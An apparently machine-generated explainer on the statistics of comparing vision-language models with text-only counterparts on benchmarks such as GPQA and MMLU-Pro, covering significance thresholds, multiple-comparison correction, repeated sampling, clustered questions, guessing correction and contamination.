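The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives scores for "GPQA" without specifying the subset. Its flagship Instruct VLM scored 3.2 points below the text-only model. If 10% of answers differed and each model took the test once, that loss would be significant on Main, where the threshold is about 2.9 points, but not on Diamond, where it is about 4.4. (These thresholds are lower than the figures in the table because a real difference right at the threshold would be detected only half the time.)

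Readers can't tell from the scores which subset the Qwen Team used. Both 30B Instruct models scored 70.4%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 198, 448 or 546 rounds to 70.4%. The team presumably averaged several attempts at each question, which would lower both thresholds by an unknown amount. The flagship's 1.2-point loss on MMLU-Pro is smaller but better established, because that test has many more questions. Likewise, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's 1.4-point format gap on MMLU was significant but its 1.1-point gap on GPQA was not.

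Testing many models also increases the risk of false positives. Sun and colleagues made 35 comparisons between typed questions and screenshots. If no gap existed anywhere, about two of these would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. They used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/35, the next below 0.05/34, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

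### Random answers and related questions

Since a model's answers can vary from one run to the next, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. If 8% of typed answers switch between right and wrong when we ask again, then most of a 10% disagreement between typed questions and screenshots is randomness. If the null test finds a significant gap, the procedure is probably flawed.

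Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with a wide spread of difficulty, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut the variance in this example by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. McNemar's test doesn't apply to averaged scores, but we can calculate the standard error from the differences between the two models' averages on each question. Miller advises against making the model less random just to reduce noise, since that can change its behaviour.

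Questions that share a passage, a patient or a scan aren't independent either. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Kotawala made the same adjustment for MMLU-Pro, grouping questions by its 14 subjects. Two models were 6.6 points apart, but the lead came mainly from particular subjects, so the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. This adjustment matters for a claim about expert knowledge in general, but the simpler calculation is enough for a claim about those 14 subjects alone. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can handle paired answers and related questions.

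A developer claiming that image training causes no loss needs more than a non-significant result, because a small test would usually give one even if there were a modest loss. The developer should decide in advance what loss counts as negligible, say 2 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within 2 points of zero (such tests normally use a 90% interval). Suppose the measured loss is 0.5 points, and on 10% of questions one model is right and the other wrong. With 2,000 questions, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7 points, which supports the claim. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, it runs from −3.2 to 4.2 points, which is too wide to support it.

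### Correcting for guesses

Lucky guesses make gaps look smaller. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / m

Suppose that k, the share of questions a model can answer without guessing, falls from 72% to 64%, and that the model guesses at random on the rest. With four options, accuracy falls from 79% to 73%, so a real loss of 8 points shows up as 6. With ten options, as on most MMLU-Pro questions, it would show up as 7.2. Gaps from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not directly comparable. Correcting for guessing is only approximate, because models can often rule out some of the options.

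Guessing also adds noise. If a model guesses on the same four-option question in two runs, it will be right in exactly one of them 37.5% of the time. If it guesses on a fifth of the questions, 7.5% of its results will differ between the runs from guessing alone, or 3.6% if the questions have ten options. A small gap also means very little when a model already scores close to chance on the typed version, because it has almost no room to do worse with images. Chance is 25% for GPQA, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

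### Memorised questions

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions during training. MMLU's questions have been public as text since 2020, but researchers who turn them into images usually make new images. A model that has memorised the text could therefore do better on the typed version without knowing more about the subject. A screenshot contains the same words, so some of this advantage may carry over, but it should be smaller when pictures replace some of the words, as in the test by Hua and colleagues.

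The blank-image control can't rule this out, because it leaves the memorised wording in place. A better control would replace the same words with typed paraphrases. If accuracy falls about as much as it does with pictures, the change of wording is causing the drop, not the images.

Another approach is to write new questions after the models' training has ended and compare the gaps on old and new questions. Suppose a VLM scores 84% on old questions when they are typed and 76% when they are screenshots, but 74% and 71% on new ones. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 3, so memorised text could account for up to 5 points of the gap on old questions. The new questions should be similar to the old ones in subject, length and difficulty, or those differences could also explain the result.

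When measuring the loss of text ability, contamination is less of a problem if both models share a backbone that had already memorised the same test questions. It becomes a problem if only one of them was trained on the test questions later. Contamination could also hide a loss if the VLM still answers memorised questions correctly but does worse on new ones.

### Models without a text-only twin

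Today's frontier models have no text-only counterparts, so *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared the text-only Qwen3 with the multimodal Qwen3-VL at two sizes as the closest substitute. One task was to rate nouns on scales such as colour and taste. The text-only models agreed better with human ratings, although learning from images might have been expected to help at least with colour. At 8 billion parameters, the correlation with human ratings was 0.70 for Qwen3 and 0.52 for Qwen3-VL; at 4 billion, it was 0.51 and 0.46. Chlapanis and colleagues call the comparison suggestive rather than causal, since the models may also differ in their training data and post-training.

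Anyone with access to a native model can measure the format gap, the recall gap and the image benefit, because these require only one model. Measuring text loss also requires a text-only model. Giving the native model only typed questions isn't a substitute, because training on images has already shaped its weights.

A developer can train a text-only control from scratch, as Wu and colleagues and the Qwen Team did, and should say whether the control matches the native model in text tokens or in computing power. Full-size controls take a lot of computing power, but smaller ones can show whether the loss grows or shrinks with scale. A developer can also save copies of a model before and after each training stage that adds images, and test them on the same typed questions. This measures the effect of those later stages, but not of images that were in the data from the start.

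Outsiders can only compare a native model with some other developer's text-only model. A law firm can use this comparison to find out which model answers its typed questions better, but it doesn't show whether learning from images made the native model worse.
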